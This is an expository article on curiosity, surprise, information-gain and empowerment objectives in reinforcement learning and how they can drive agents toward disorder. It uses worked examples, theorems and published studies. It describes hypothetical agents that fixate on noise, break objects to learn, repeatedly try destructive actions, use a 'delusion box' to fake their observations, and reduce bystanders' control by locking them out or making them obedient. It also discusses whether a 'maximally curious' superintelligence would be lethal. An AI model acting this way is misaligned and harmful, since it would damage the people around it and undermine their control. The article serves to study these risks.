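# Curiosity, surprise and empowerment objectives as causes of disorder in AI agents

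## The objectives and what counts as disorder

An intrinsic reward is a training signal that an artificial agent computes from its own experience and its own models, regardless of whether it has done anything a person asked for. Most of the worry about disorder concerns two families of intrinsic reward. Curiosity rewards rise when the agent meets something new or something it failed to predict. Empowerment rewards rise when the agent has control over what it will observe next. Designers use both to get agents to explore, but a reward for the unexpected might train an agent to prefer noise to order, and a reward for control might train it to take control away from somebody else. Whether either happens depends a good deal on the exact formula, and similar formulas can lead to very different behaviour in the long run.

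### Task reward and intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that links observed states to actions is its policy. The objective, as Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains it, is the expected return: the total reward the agent can expect from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the largest value of

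J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. To say that an agent "seeks" something is shorthand for the result of this process: training has made the actions that led to that thing more probable.

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent does not start out knowing P. Many agents learn an approximation P̂, called a world model.

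In the ordinary case the reward comes from a task that people set, such as points in a game. This works badly when reward is rare. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard example. The Deep Q-Network, an early system that learned Atari games from the screen, explored by taking an occasional random action, and that was enough for superhuman play on many games. On Montezuma's Revenge, where points are extremely sparse, it did worse than a human novice. Random fumbling almost never reached the first reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Achiam and Sastry found the same thing on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards: a strong learning algorithm with no exploration bonus had a median score of zero on every one of them, and a bonus for surprise produced good results on all five. The fix is to train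 on a sum,

r′ = r + η · r_int

where r is the task reward, r_int the intrinsic reward and η a weight that the designer picks.

The other use involves no task. A developer may want an agent to learn how an environment works before anyone has decided what the agent is for. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Merits of Curiosity*. They let agents explore for 2,000 steps on intrinsic reward alone, then gave them a goal and counted how many steps each agent needed to reach it. An agent that already has a good world model has an advantage in this test.

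Barto also points out that the same learning algorithm works regardless of where the reward comes from. This matters for disorder because the abilities that let reinforcement learning find clever routes to a high game score also make it equally good at finding clever routes to surprise, including ones the designer did not have in mind.

### Rewards for the new and the unexpected

The idea of building something like curiosity into a machine is older than its use as a reward. Barto mentions AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used hand-written rules to search for what was interesting. Curiosity as a reward for a learning agent goes back to Schmidhuber (1991), who proposed in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* to reward the controller whenever the world model's predictions were wrong. The controller then brings about situations that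 the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its errors shrink and so does the reward, and the controller moves on, which is the "boredom" of the title.

Prediction-error reward, or surprise, comes in two common forms. One is the distance between the predicted observation and the real one, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖, where f is the model's single best guess. The other is the surprisal:

r = −log₂ P̂(s′ | s, a)

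The reward is larger when the world model assigned a lower probability to the outcome. An outcome with an assigned probability of 1/8 gives a reward of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 gives no reward.

Schmidhuber identified the weakness of this reward almost at once. In an environment with real chance in it, wrote Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the controller will end up concentrating on what is "inherently unpredictable", because the model keeps making errors there and the errors keep producing reward. Some notation makes the reason plain. The entropy of an uncertain outcome Y is its average unpredictability,

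H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. As Achiam and Sastry set it out, the average surprisal of a transition is the sum of two parts:

average surprisal = KL(P ‖ P̂) + H(P)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they agree. The first part is therefore the gap between the model and the truth, which learning can close. The second is the entropy of the world itself, or noise, which learning cannot reduce. A designer would like to reward only the first part, but subtracting the second requires the true probabilities, and an agent that had those would not need a world model. Achiam and Sastry drop the entropy term as an approximation and argue that this may do no harm, provided the agent finds the task reward before its model is good enough for noise to dominate. That argument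 is reasonable for a game with a reward to find, but it does little to justify the approximation for an agent that runs indefinitely with no task.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the improvement of the model and ignore the size of its errors. This is learning progress. In his version the controller maximises the expected discounted sum of future changes in the reliability of the model's predictions. Achiam and Sastry use a simpler form,

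r = log₂ P̂_new(s′ | s, a) − log₂ P̂_old(s′ | s, a)

where the new model has had a few more rounds of training than the old one. The agent earns reward to the extent that its predictions have got better. Schmidhuber tried the principle in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and the model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The comparison was only with random search, though. The experiment shows that learning progress beats wandering about; it has no figure for how much time the older mismatch reward would have lost to the random parts.

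Information gain is a close relative:

r = KL( P̂_before(· | s, a) ‖ P̂_after(· | s, a) )

Information gain rewards an observation in proportion to how far it moved the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Unlike learning progress, which is negative when an update makes predictions worse, information gain cannot be negative. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that some versions instead measure what an observation reveals about the current state of the world. Under those versions, every throw of a fair die earns the agent about 2.6 bits of reward for revealing which of the six faces came up, however many times the agent has thrown it, whereas an agent rewarded for learning the rules of the die would soon run out of things to learn.

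Novelty reward leaves prediction out of it:

r = −log₂ p_N(s′)

Here p_N(s′) is the share of the agent's past visits that went to state s′, with a small correction that keeps the share of an unvisited state above zero. The reward is highest for states the agent has seldom or never visited. Gruaz and colleagues show that the long-run average of this reward equals the entropy of the agent's visits, so the agent does best by visiting every state it can reach equally often.

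By 2010, when Schmidhuber surveyed two decades of this work, the target had become regularities that were previously unknown "but learnable". The requirement that they be learnable separates learning progress and information gain from plain surprise.

### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from a different field, artificial life. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) observed in *Empowerment* that evolution gives feedback mostly through death, which is slow and crude for a small population. They looked for a measure that any organism could use locally, whatever its body or niche. One clue came from games like Othello, where players improved once they understood mobility, the number of moves open to a player. They thought sugar around a bacterium and money in a bank account were valuable for a similar reason, since both provide more options. A companion paper by the same researchers that year, *All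 Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also set out the idea.

Counting available actions is too crude a measure, because two actions may have the same effect and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treated a sequence of n actions as a message that the agent sends into the world, and its sensor reading n steps later as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

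𝔈 = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aₜⁿ is the sequence of n actions that starts at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the later sensor reading, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. I is the mutual information. For a single step from a known state it is

I(A ; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

that is, the variety of possible next observations minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In plain words, empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. Noise lowers it, and so does having only one thing to do.

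Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define empowerment as a measure of control and the ability to sense it together, so control that the agent cannot perceive does not count. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never sense the result, you will never know you have that power.

Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. Belikov describes a tiny world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step. The screen shows nothing informative until the agent has acted twice, then shows whether the two choices differed. At the start, one-step empowerment is zero because no single action has a visible effect, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

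Empowerment is a property of a situation rather than of an agent's behaviour, because the formula uses the best possible choice of actions. The same quantity computed for the actions an agent actually takes is its effective empowerment, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment. For example, owning a car raises a person's empowerment even if they never drive it, but it raises their effective empowerment only if they drive.

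### A screen with eight buttons

Suppose an agent sits in front of a screen with eight channels and eight buttons. It presses a button, a channel appears, and the next press starts afresh. There are three versions of the screen.

On screen (a), the buttons have no effect on which of the eight channels appears. Each press brings up a channel at random, with probability 1/8 for each, so even a perfect world model has a surprisal of log₂ 8 = 3 bits on every press. Empowerment is 0 because knowing which button the agent pressed gives no information about the channel.

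On screen (b), each button has its own channel. Once the agent has learned which button shows which channel, surprisal is 0. Empowerment is 3 bits because the agent can choose any of eight distinguishable results.

On screen (c) each button works half the time and otherwise produces a uniformly random channel. The random draw sometimes lands on the right channel by luck, so a button's own channel appears with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 and each of the other seven with probability 1/16. The average surprisal for a perfect model is

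(9/16) · log₂(16/9) + 7 · (1/16) · log₂ 16 ≈ 0.47 + 1.75 ≈ 2.2 bits

If the agent presses all the buttons equally often, all eight channels are equally common and the entropy of the result is 3 bits. Empowerment is therefore 3 − 2.2 ≈ 0.8 bits.

| Screen | Surprise after learning | Empowerment | Information gain after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) every button random | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
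| (b) every button reliable | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| (c) every button works half the time | about 2.2 bits | about 0.8 bits | 0 bits |

The two middle columns add up to 3 bits in every row because the variety on the screen is always 3 bits when the agent presses all the buttons equally often. Surprise is the part of that variety that comes from chance, and empowerment is the part that comes from the agent's choice. Given a free choice of screens, a fully trained surprise-seeker would settle at (a) and an empowerment-seeker at (b). An agent seeking information gain would have no reason to stay at any of them. Novelty reward averages 3 bits on all three screens with even pressing, so it does not distinguish between them.

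These figures are for an agent that has finished learning, and they are quite different at the start. The simple world model that Gruaz and colleagues use estimates each probability from counts, starting from a uniform guess worth one observation. The first press of a button yields 3 bits of surprisal and about 0.6 bits of information gain on every screen, since the agent cannot yet know which kind of screen it has. On screen (b), the second press of the same button yields only 0.83 bits of surprisal, and after a hundred presses the figure is near 0.01. On screen (a), if one button has produced each channel ten times in eighty presses, the eighty-first press still yields 3 bits of surprisal but only about 0.0007 bits of information gain. A reward that leads the agent to noise and one that does not can therefore produce much the same behaviour for a while, and an experiment has to run well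 past the point where the world model has stopped improving before it can separate them.

### Four kinds of disorder

"Disorder" could mean several things in this setting, and an agent may cause one kind without causing the others.

An agent may seek randomness by going to an existing source of noise or staying there. Screen (a) is the pure case, known as the noisy-TV problem after a television showing static. In the simulations of Gruaz and colleagues, surprise-seeking agents tended to stay in the one room where actions led to a random neighbouring state, even after they had learned enough about the rest of the environment. The noise would exist without the agent, so this behaviour is mainly a problem for whoever wanted the agent to do something else.

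An agent may also add randomness to the world. Belikov imagines a robot that has a notebook and is rewarded for actions it can later read back from its surroundings. The most rewarding policy is to choose each symbol with equal probability, so the robot might fill the notebook with gibberish. Randomness depends on what the observer knows, so a person would see noise in pages that are a perfect record of the robot's choices to the robot itself.

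A third possibility is that the agent disturbs its surroundings through side effects, which are changes that its objective neither requires nor penalises. Side effects need not be random. Belikov's example of an agent stuck in a rut is one that keeps flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds at once. Every flip is predictable, so measuring entropy would not reveal a problem, even if the switch controls the heating in somebody's house and the flipping disturbs the people who live there.

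Finally, an agent may reduce other people's control, which we can measure by applying the empowerment formula to them instead of the agent. Bystander disempowerment is the fall in a third party's effective empowerment that an assistant's policy causes, compared with a reference policy such as doing nothing. Suppose a bystander uses all the buttons of screen (b) equally, and an assistant working on another task interferes with the wiring so that the screen behaves like screen (c). The bystander's effective empowerment drops from 3 bits to about 0.8, a loss of 2.2 bits. The loss here comes from noise, but an assistant that locked the screen on one channel would remove all 3 bits while making the room more orderly.

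That last case shows why the four kinds of disorder should be kept separate, since evidence for one is at best weak evidence for another. An agent that seeks surprise may waste years watching static without harming anyone, while an agent that seeks empowerment may keep its own environment very orderly at the expense of everyone else in it.

The kinds of evidence also differ in what they can establish. Mathematics can establish what a perfect maximiser of a given reward would do in a given environment, as with the three screens, but not whether training produces anything close to a maximiser. In games and simulators, researchers can change only the reward and so show that it caused the behaviour, at least in a world that small. Tests of remedies help identify the mechanism. If an agent loses interest in static once its reward excludes irreducible noise, then the noise term caused the interest.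 Measurements of language-model agents can show how systems in actual use treat randomness and other people's options, but the behaviour alone does not reveal which part of training produced it. Another kind of evidence is an argument about open-ended agents, which keep generating new and learnable behaviours, problems or artefacts with no fixed end goal. Such an argument can show that a danger is coherent and suggest where to look for it, but experiments are needed to find out how often it would arise.

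## Theory of agents that seek surprise or information

### The limit of prediction-error reward

Suppose an agent's only reward is surprisal, −log₂ P̂(s′ | s, a), and its world model has become perfect, so that P̂ = P. The average reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[ −log₂ P̂(s′ | s, a) ] = −Σ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a) = H(S′ | s, a)

Learning has closed the gap between model and truth, and only the entropy is left. Putting this into the formula for the expected return gives

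J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

and nothing in that sum depends on what the agent has yet to learn. As Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out, such an agent will look for the transitions with the highest entropy. This step is a theorem, though it assumes a perfect model, a perfect maximiser and no other reward.

The best policy also depends on distance. Suppose the agent can toss a coin within reach, worth 1 bit per toss, or walk to a random eight-channel screen, worth 3 bits per press, with nothing unpredictable on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent will walk up to 109 steps to reach the screen, but with a factor of 0.9 it will walk at most 10. If the screen is farther away, it stays and tosses the coin.

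The entropy depends on the action as well as the state, so the agent has as much reason to start a random process as to visit one. For example, a coin lying on a table gives the agent no reward until it tosses the coin. But the agent can't gain surprisal just by choosing its actions at random, because the world model is given the action before it predicts the outcome.

The squared-error reward that Burda and colleagues use in practice has a slightly different limit, the variance of the outcome, because the best single guess is the average outcome. An agent with this reward prefers large unpredictable changes to a large number of possible ones. A light that flashes at random between black and white gives it more reward than a panel that switches at random among eight nearly identical greys, although the panel has three times the entropy.

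When an agent also has a task reward, the value of noise can be compared with the value of the task. With an intrinsic weight η of 0.1, the random screen is worth 0.3 per step, or 30 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent would choose it over a one-off task reward of 20. Achiam and Sastry hoped that an agent would find the task reward before noise came to dominate, but this example shows that finding it first may not be enough, because the task reward also has to be large enough to outweigh the noise.

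### Noise in a world without chance

In a fully deterministic world every transition has zero entropy, so an agent that seeks surprise would get no reward if its model were perfect. But Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple class of models or an incomplete view of the environment can each produce the same attraction as true randomness.

A weak model can keep an agent surprised even in a deterministic world. Such a world adds no entropy to average surprisal, but the gap between model and truth never closes if the best model the agent can learn cannot represent the rule. For example, a screen that shows the digits of π in base 8, one after another, is deterministic. A world model that cannot calculate π can still do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/8, so the agent receives 3 bits of reward per digit for as long as it watches.

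Partial observation has a similar effect. The order of a shuffled deck is fixed before anyone turns over a card, but an agent that cannot see the faces still gains log₂ 52, or about 5.7, bits of information from the first card. After going through the deck, the agent can shuffle it and start again. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best available model. Only the first makes prediction error a useful guide to exploration, but the reward does not distinguish among the four.

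In chaotic systems, improving an agent's sensor does not stop it from being surprised. A simple example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part. Each step shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left. If a sensor reads the first three digits, the agent can predict the first two digits of the next reading but not the third, which was beyond the sensor's range. If the starting number is chosen uniformly at random, the agent gets 1 bit of surprise at every step, forever. A sensor that reads a thousand digits lets the agent forecast much further ahead, but the last digit of each reading is still new, so the reward is still 1 bit per step.

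Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that an agent in a deterministic but chaotic world benefits from treating the effects of its actions as probabilistic. A glass knocked to the floor usually shatters, but no practical model can predict where the pieces will land. A surprise-seeking agent can therefore get noise from a falling glass that it can't get from an intact one on a shelf, so its objective begins to favour disturbing the surroundings as well as watching static. How strongly it favours disturbance depends on what the world model tries to predict, and no theorem settles the question.

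Other people are hard to predict because their thoughts are hidden, no available model captures them fully, and they react to what the agent does. An agent rewarded for prediction error might therefore learn to provoke people, since a startled person is less predictable than a bored one. However, an agent that predicts raw pixels should prefer random static, because one black-and-white frame of it on a screen of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits of entropy, while a person choosing among eight replies supplies at most 3. People become the better source of prediction error if the designer has filtered out meaningless visual noise but kept what people say and do.

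### Two ways to reward knowledge

The clearest theory of what happens when the noise term disappears comes from work on idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent that needs no teacher or external reward and whose goal is to explore its world completely.

The agent begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment. In the "universal" version the list contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w_ν, which is the agent's degree of belief in it, and the agent predicts the next observation e by averaging over the list:

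ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

Now suppose all the hypotheses are deterministic. Each one gives an observation a probability of either 0 or 1, so ξ(e) is simply the total weight of the hypotheses that predicted e. An observation with ξ(e) = 1/8 refutes seven eighths of the agent's beliefs by weight. In such a world an improbable observation has to be an informative one, and it makes sense to reward improbability. *AIXIjs*, a software demonstration of these agents, covers two utility functions that do this:

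u_Square(e) = −ξ(e)

u_Shannon(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

The Shannon utility is surprisal with ξ as the world model. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that it grows without limit as events get rarer, while the square utility never rises above zero. In deterministic environments, both agents provably approach the best possible behaviour as measured by their own utility.

The proof does not carry over to environments with chance in them. There the expected Shannon utility is the entropy of ξ, which splits into two parts:

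Ent(ξ) = Σ w_ν KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ w_ν Ent(ν)

The first part measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ from the agent's overall prediction, a difference that observations can help resolve. The second part measures the noise predicted under each hypothesis. A rich enough noise generator makes the second part outweigh anything the agent could gain by exploring.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, has the utility

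u_KL(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

which is the drop in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. A single confusing observation can make this negative, but its expected value never is. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by ν(e)/ξ(e), and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over everything the agent might see gives

E[u_KL] = Σ w_ν KL(ν ‖ ξ)

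This is only the first part of the split. If all the hypotheses agree that a screen is random, then ν = ξ on that screen for every hypothesis ν, so watching it has no value.

Suppose an agent faces the random eight-channel screen, which it already understands, and a closed door with either a red or a blue room behind it. The outcome of pressing a button on the screen has 3 bits of entropy, and the outcome of opening the door has 1, so the Shannon agent keeps pressing the button. KL-KSA expects to gain 0 bits of information from the screen and 1 bit from the door, so it opens the door, after which it has nothing more to learn from either. *Hooked on Noise* demonstrates a similar comparison in a small grid with one tile that produces random observations. The Square and Shannon agents got stuck on the tile and failed to explore, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

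Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading into traps with no way out. Inside a trap, the agent observes the same thing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn there. These results apply to an ideal agent. Real agents can only approximate information gain, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says the usual approximations need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to video.

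Orseau thought knowledge had another advantage over reward as a goal. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had earlier imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-seeker would use the box to show itself the maximum reward, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something predictable. The knowledge-seeker would not use it for long, since the real world is more complex than anything the box can show it. Ring and Orseau argue for this more than they prove it, and their knowledge-seeker was the early kind, which is rewarded for improbable observations.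 Orseau conceded in the interview that this kind might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion too.

### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask how much an agent must explore to be sure it has not missed a better policy. Their agents seek ordinary reward, between 0 and 1 at each step, and explore only for this purpose.

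Write V^π for the value of a policy: the average future reward that the agent can expect from its present position, with later rewards counting for less. Write V* for the value of the best possible policy from that same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the running average of this gap goes to zero. Neither is a demanding standard in one respect, because the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no exit is behaving optimally, since nobody else could do better from there.

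Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get back to any state from any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues instead assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents found so far run into the same trouble even where a heaven exists.

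The proof uses a lemma called "Try Everything". For any computable way of behaving, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will behave that way in that situation for that many steps infinitely often. Suppose the agent instead gave up for good after the tenth attempt. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one through ten attempts but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would give up there too and repeatedly fall short of the best policy, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent therefore has to make the eleventh attempt, and by the same reasoning the twelfth.

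To prove the theorem, suppose some behaviour has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and the opportunity to try it keeps recurring. The agent takes the opportunity infinitely often, and its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 37% for a thousand attempts and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. Otherwise, the opportunities eventually stop coming, and the agent can no longer destroy itself even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became true. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities recur with some regularity.

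The theorem covers any event definable from the agent's history of actions and observations; destruction is only the example in the title. This broad scope matters more for disorder than the agent's own fate does. If flooding the building shows up in the agent's observations and the chance to do it keeps recurring, the agent eventually floods the building. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and it might take longer than any real agent will run.

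Two of the agents that the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, use expected information gain to decide when to explore. While exploring, they behave like KL-KSA, so noise does not attract them. They explore less and less over time, because an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. But they never stop exploring altogether, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, another attempt has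 a value of at most about 0.46, so an agent that acts on its own beliefs stops exploring. It may miss higher rewards that start at step 101, but Cohen and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable, given what the theorem implies for agents that keep exploring.

Cohen and colleagues also propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, usually maximises expected reward on its own but sometimes hands control to the mentor, and it is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible and that rewards in the far future count for little.

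Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. The result illustrates the idea well, but the mentor had been told where the traps were, and real explorers lack that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, since it may still generalise badly and end in disaster while exploiting what it believes.

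*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* compares the arrangement to raising a child, whose parents try to make sure that the child can recover from any mistakes it is able to make. In a forum discussion of the paper, one contributor adds that even an agent that does not set out to try everything faces a trade-off between learning and staying safe, and that parents can steer it towards situations where the trade-off is milder.

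### Whether immunity to noise makes an agent harmless

KL-KSA ignores static and avoids traps, but the theorems do not show that information gain is safe to maximise. The agent avoids traps because they would cut off its supply of information, and that reason does not extend to traps for other people. Its utility depends only on its beliefs, so a vase has value only for what the agent can learn from it.

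An agent can learn some things about a vase only by breaking it. Lange and Kording stress that watching and intervening are different sources of knowledge, and that no amount of passive data can replace intervening when hidden factors drive what the agent sees. Suppose an agent has a shelf of identical vases, thinks the height at which they break is equally likely to be any of eight values, and observes the result of each drop without noise. Watching the shelf yields 0 bits. Dropping a vase from the middle height yields 1 bit, and three well-chosen drops yield all 3 bits. Each of these drops has an even chance of breaking a vase, so the agent breaks 1.5 vases on average.

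The damage in this example eventually ends. It is a theorem that if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, its total expected information gain cannot exceed that uncertainty. A surprise-seeking agent has no such limit and could keep dropping vases because it cannot predict how they will break. But the theorem limits bits of information, not harm, and there is no fixed relation between the two. Gaining one bit might mean breaking a vase or a dam. The information-seeking agent may also never run out of hypotheses to test. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The date can always be moved later, so in the most general settings some hypotheses survive whatever the agent observes.

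Once the agent has learned all it can by watching, further watching yields 0 bits. If its objective includes no penalties, a destructive experiment that yields even a thousandth of a bit is then the better choice. Before that point, the agent has a reason for restraint, because burning a library destroys whatever it has not yet read. That reason disappears as it finishes reading.

It is less clear whether an agent that has already learned the rules of its world could get more reward by changing it. As Orseau points out, an ideal agent that can work out every consequence of a change learns nothing from making it. But a real agent has limited computing power, so a rearranged world may be full of regularities that are new to it and learnable. Knowing the laws of chemistry, for example, does not tell anyone what a new mixture will do. And if an agent's measure of information gain rewards every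 throw of a die, the agent can create new things to find out by disturbing its surroundings. These are only arguments, and no theorem gives the size of the effect.

The same gap appears in the dispute over curiosity as a safety plan. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed that his company xAI build a "maximally curious" AI, arguing that it would find humanity more interesting than a world without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) criticised the plan soon afterwards. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a later supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence devoted to truth would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient means of producing truths. Musk is right that people are informative, but information gain would give an agent a reason to keep them around only while it had more to learn from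 them than from other uses of the same resources. It would give no reason to leave them free, since experiments on people are informative too. The claim that such an agent would be lethal needs further premises about how much power it has and what else it could study, which the mathematics of information gain does not supply.

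## Theory of agents that seek empowerment

An agent that seeks empowerment does not use up control the way an agent that seeks information can use up what there is to learn. A working lever gives it as much empowerment on the thousandth pull as on the first. Its long-run behavior therefore depends on which kinds of control provide the most empowerment, measured in bits.

### Variety that the agent can choose

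With the agent's current state s written in, the single-step formula for empowerment subtracts unpredictability from variety:

I(A ; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) interprets the formula as rewarding both diversity among reachable states and certainty about where the agent is going. Kiefer (2025) calls these variety and controllability in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*.

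In a deterministic world, each action has only one possible outcome, so empowerment depends only on how many different states the agent can reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains that the agent then heads for the state from which it can reach the most other states in a set number of steps. In Belikov's example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. The central cell has an empowerment of 2 bits, and a corner has about 1.6 bits if a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The formula rewards having options nearby rather than exploring, so an agent may settle in a small area where it can switch between many states and never explore the rest.

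Empowerment is the variety of possible outcomes minus how unpredictable they remain once the agent's action is known, so noise that the agent cannot affect cancels out. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) points out that an agent seeking higher empowerment will take actions that are atypical of the system's natural dynamics. For instance, a stick left alone falls flat, but the agent would keep it balanced on its end, where it can choose which way the stick falls. The balanced stick looks orderly, but keeping it upright takes constant interference.

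*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects empowerment to learned helplessness, the theory that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or no effect. An empowerment-seeking agent avoids such situations too, and other people are a common source of random effects. Suppose an agent controls a dial with four heating settings, and half the time a housemate moves it to a random setting before the agent looks again. The agent's empowerment over the dial is about 0.45 bits, and locking the housemate out raises it to 2 bits.

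However, the agent's incentive is to remove unpredictability, which it can do without removing people. A housemate who always turns the dial one notch further doesn't reduce the agent's empowerment, because the agent can allow for it. Belikov notes that empowerment can stay high among agents whose behaviour is regular or submissive, and that communication extends an agent's reach through what others do. A housemate who reliably carries out any of 16 distinguishable requests gives the agent 4 bits of empowerment, more than the dial does. Under the theory, the agent therefore has more reason to make people obedient than to get rid of them. The housemate has zero effective empowerment over the heating whether they are locked out, rigidly regular or obedient.

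An agent's influence counts toward its empowerment only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) also notes. The agent therefore has a reason to watch whatever it can affect, and no reason to cause or prevent damage it will never see.

### Predictable to the agent, unpredictable to everyone else

An outsider who sees the current state and knows the agent's policy, but not the action it has just picked, has uncertainty H(S′ | s) about the next state. The agent also knows its action, so its uncertainty is H(S′ | A, s). Effective empowerment is the outsider's uncertainty minus the agent's. Training an agent to maximise it therefore rewards the agent for widening the gap between what it can predict and what the outsider can.

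The reward that Belikov derives for use in training shows how this works:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

Here q is a learned model that predicts the action from the states before and after it. The reward is high when q can easily recover the action and the policy rarely picks it. An agent that picks each of four distinguishable actions equally often earns 2 bits per action. If it picks one of them 90% of the time and the other three equally often, it averages 0.63 bits, and if it always picks the same one, it earns nothing.

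This pressure to vary disappears if the reward is empowerment itself, which depends on the agent's state and not on what it does there. The agent can increase its reward only by moving to a state with higher empowerment. Once there, it may stay still or repeat one action forever, which makes it easy for an outsider to predict.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call empowerment "potential empowerment" and effective empowerment "actual empowerment". They calculate both for a small maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. An agent that enters either arm is trapped there, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm holds the cheese. An agent planning one step ahead starts with 1 bit of potential empowerment, because it can't tell the two arms apart. It has 0 bits in either arm and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after visiting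 the cue. Learning therefore raises potential empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment behaves in some ways like a curious one. An agent that seeks cheese instead always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout.
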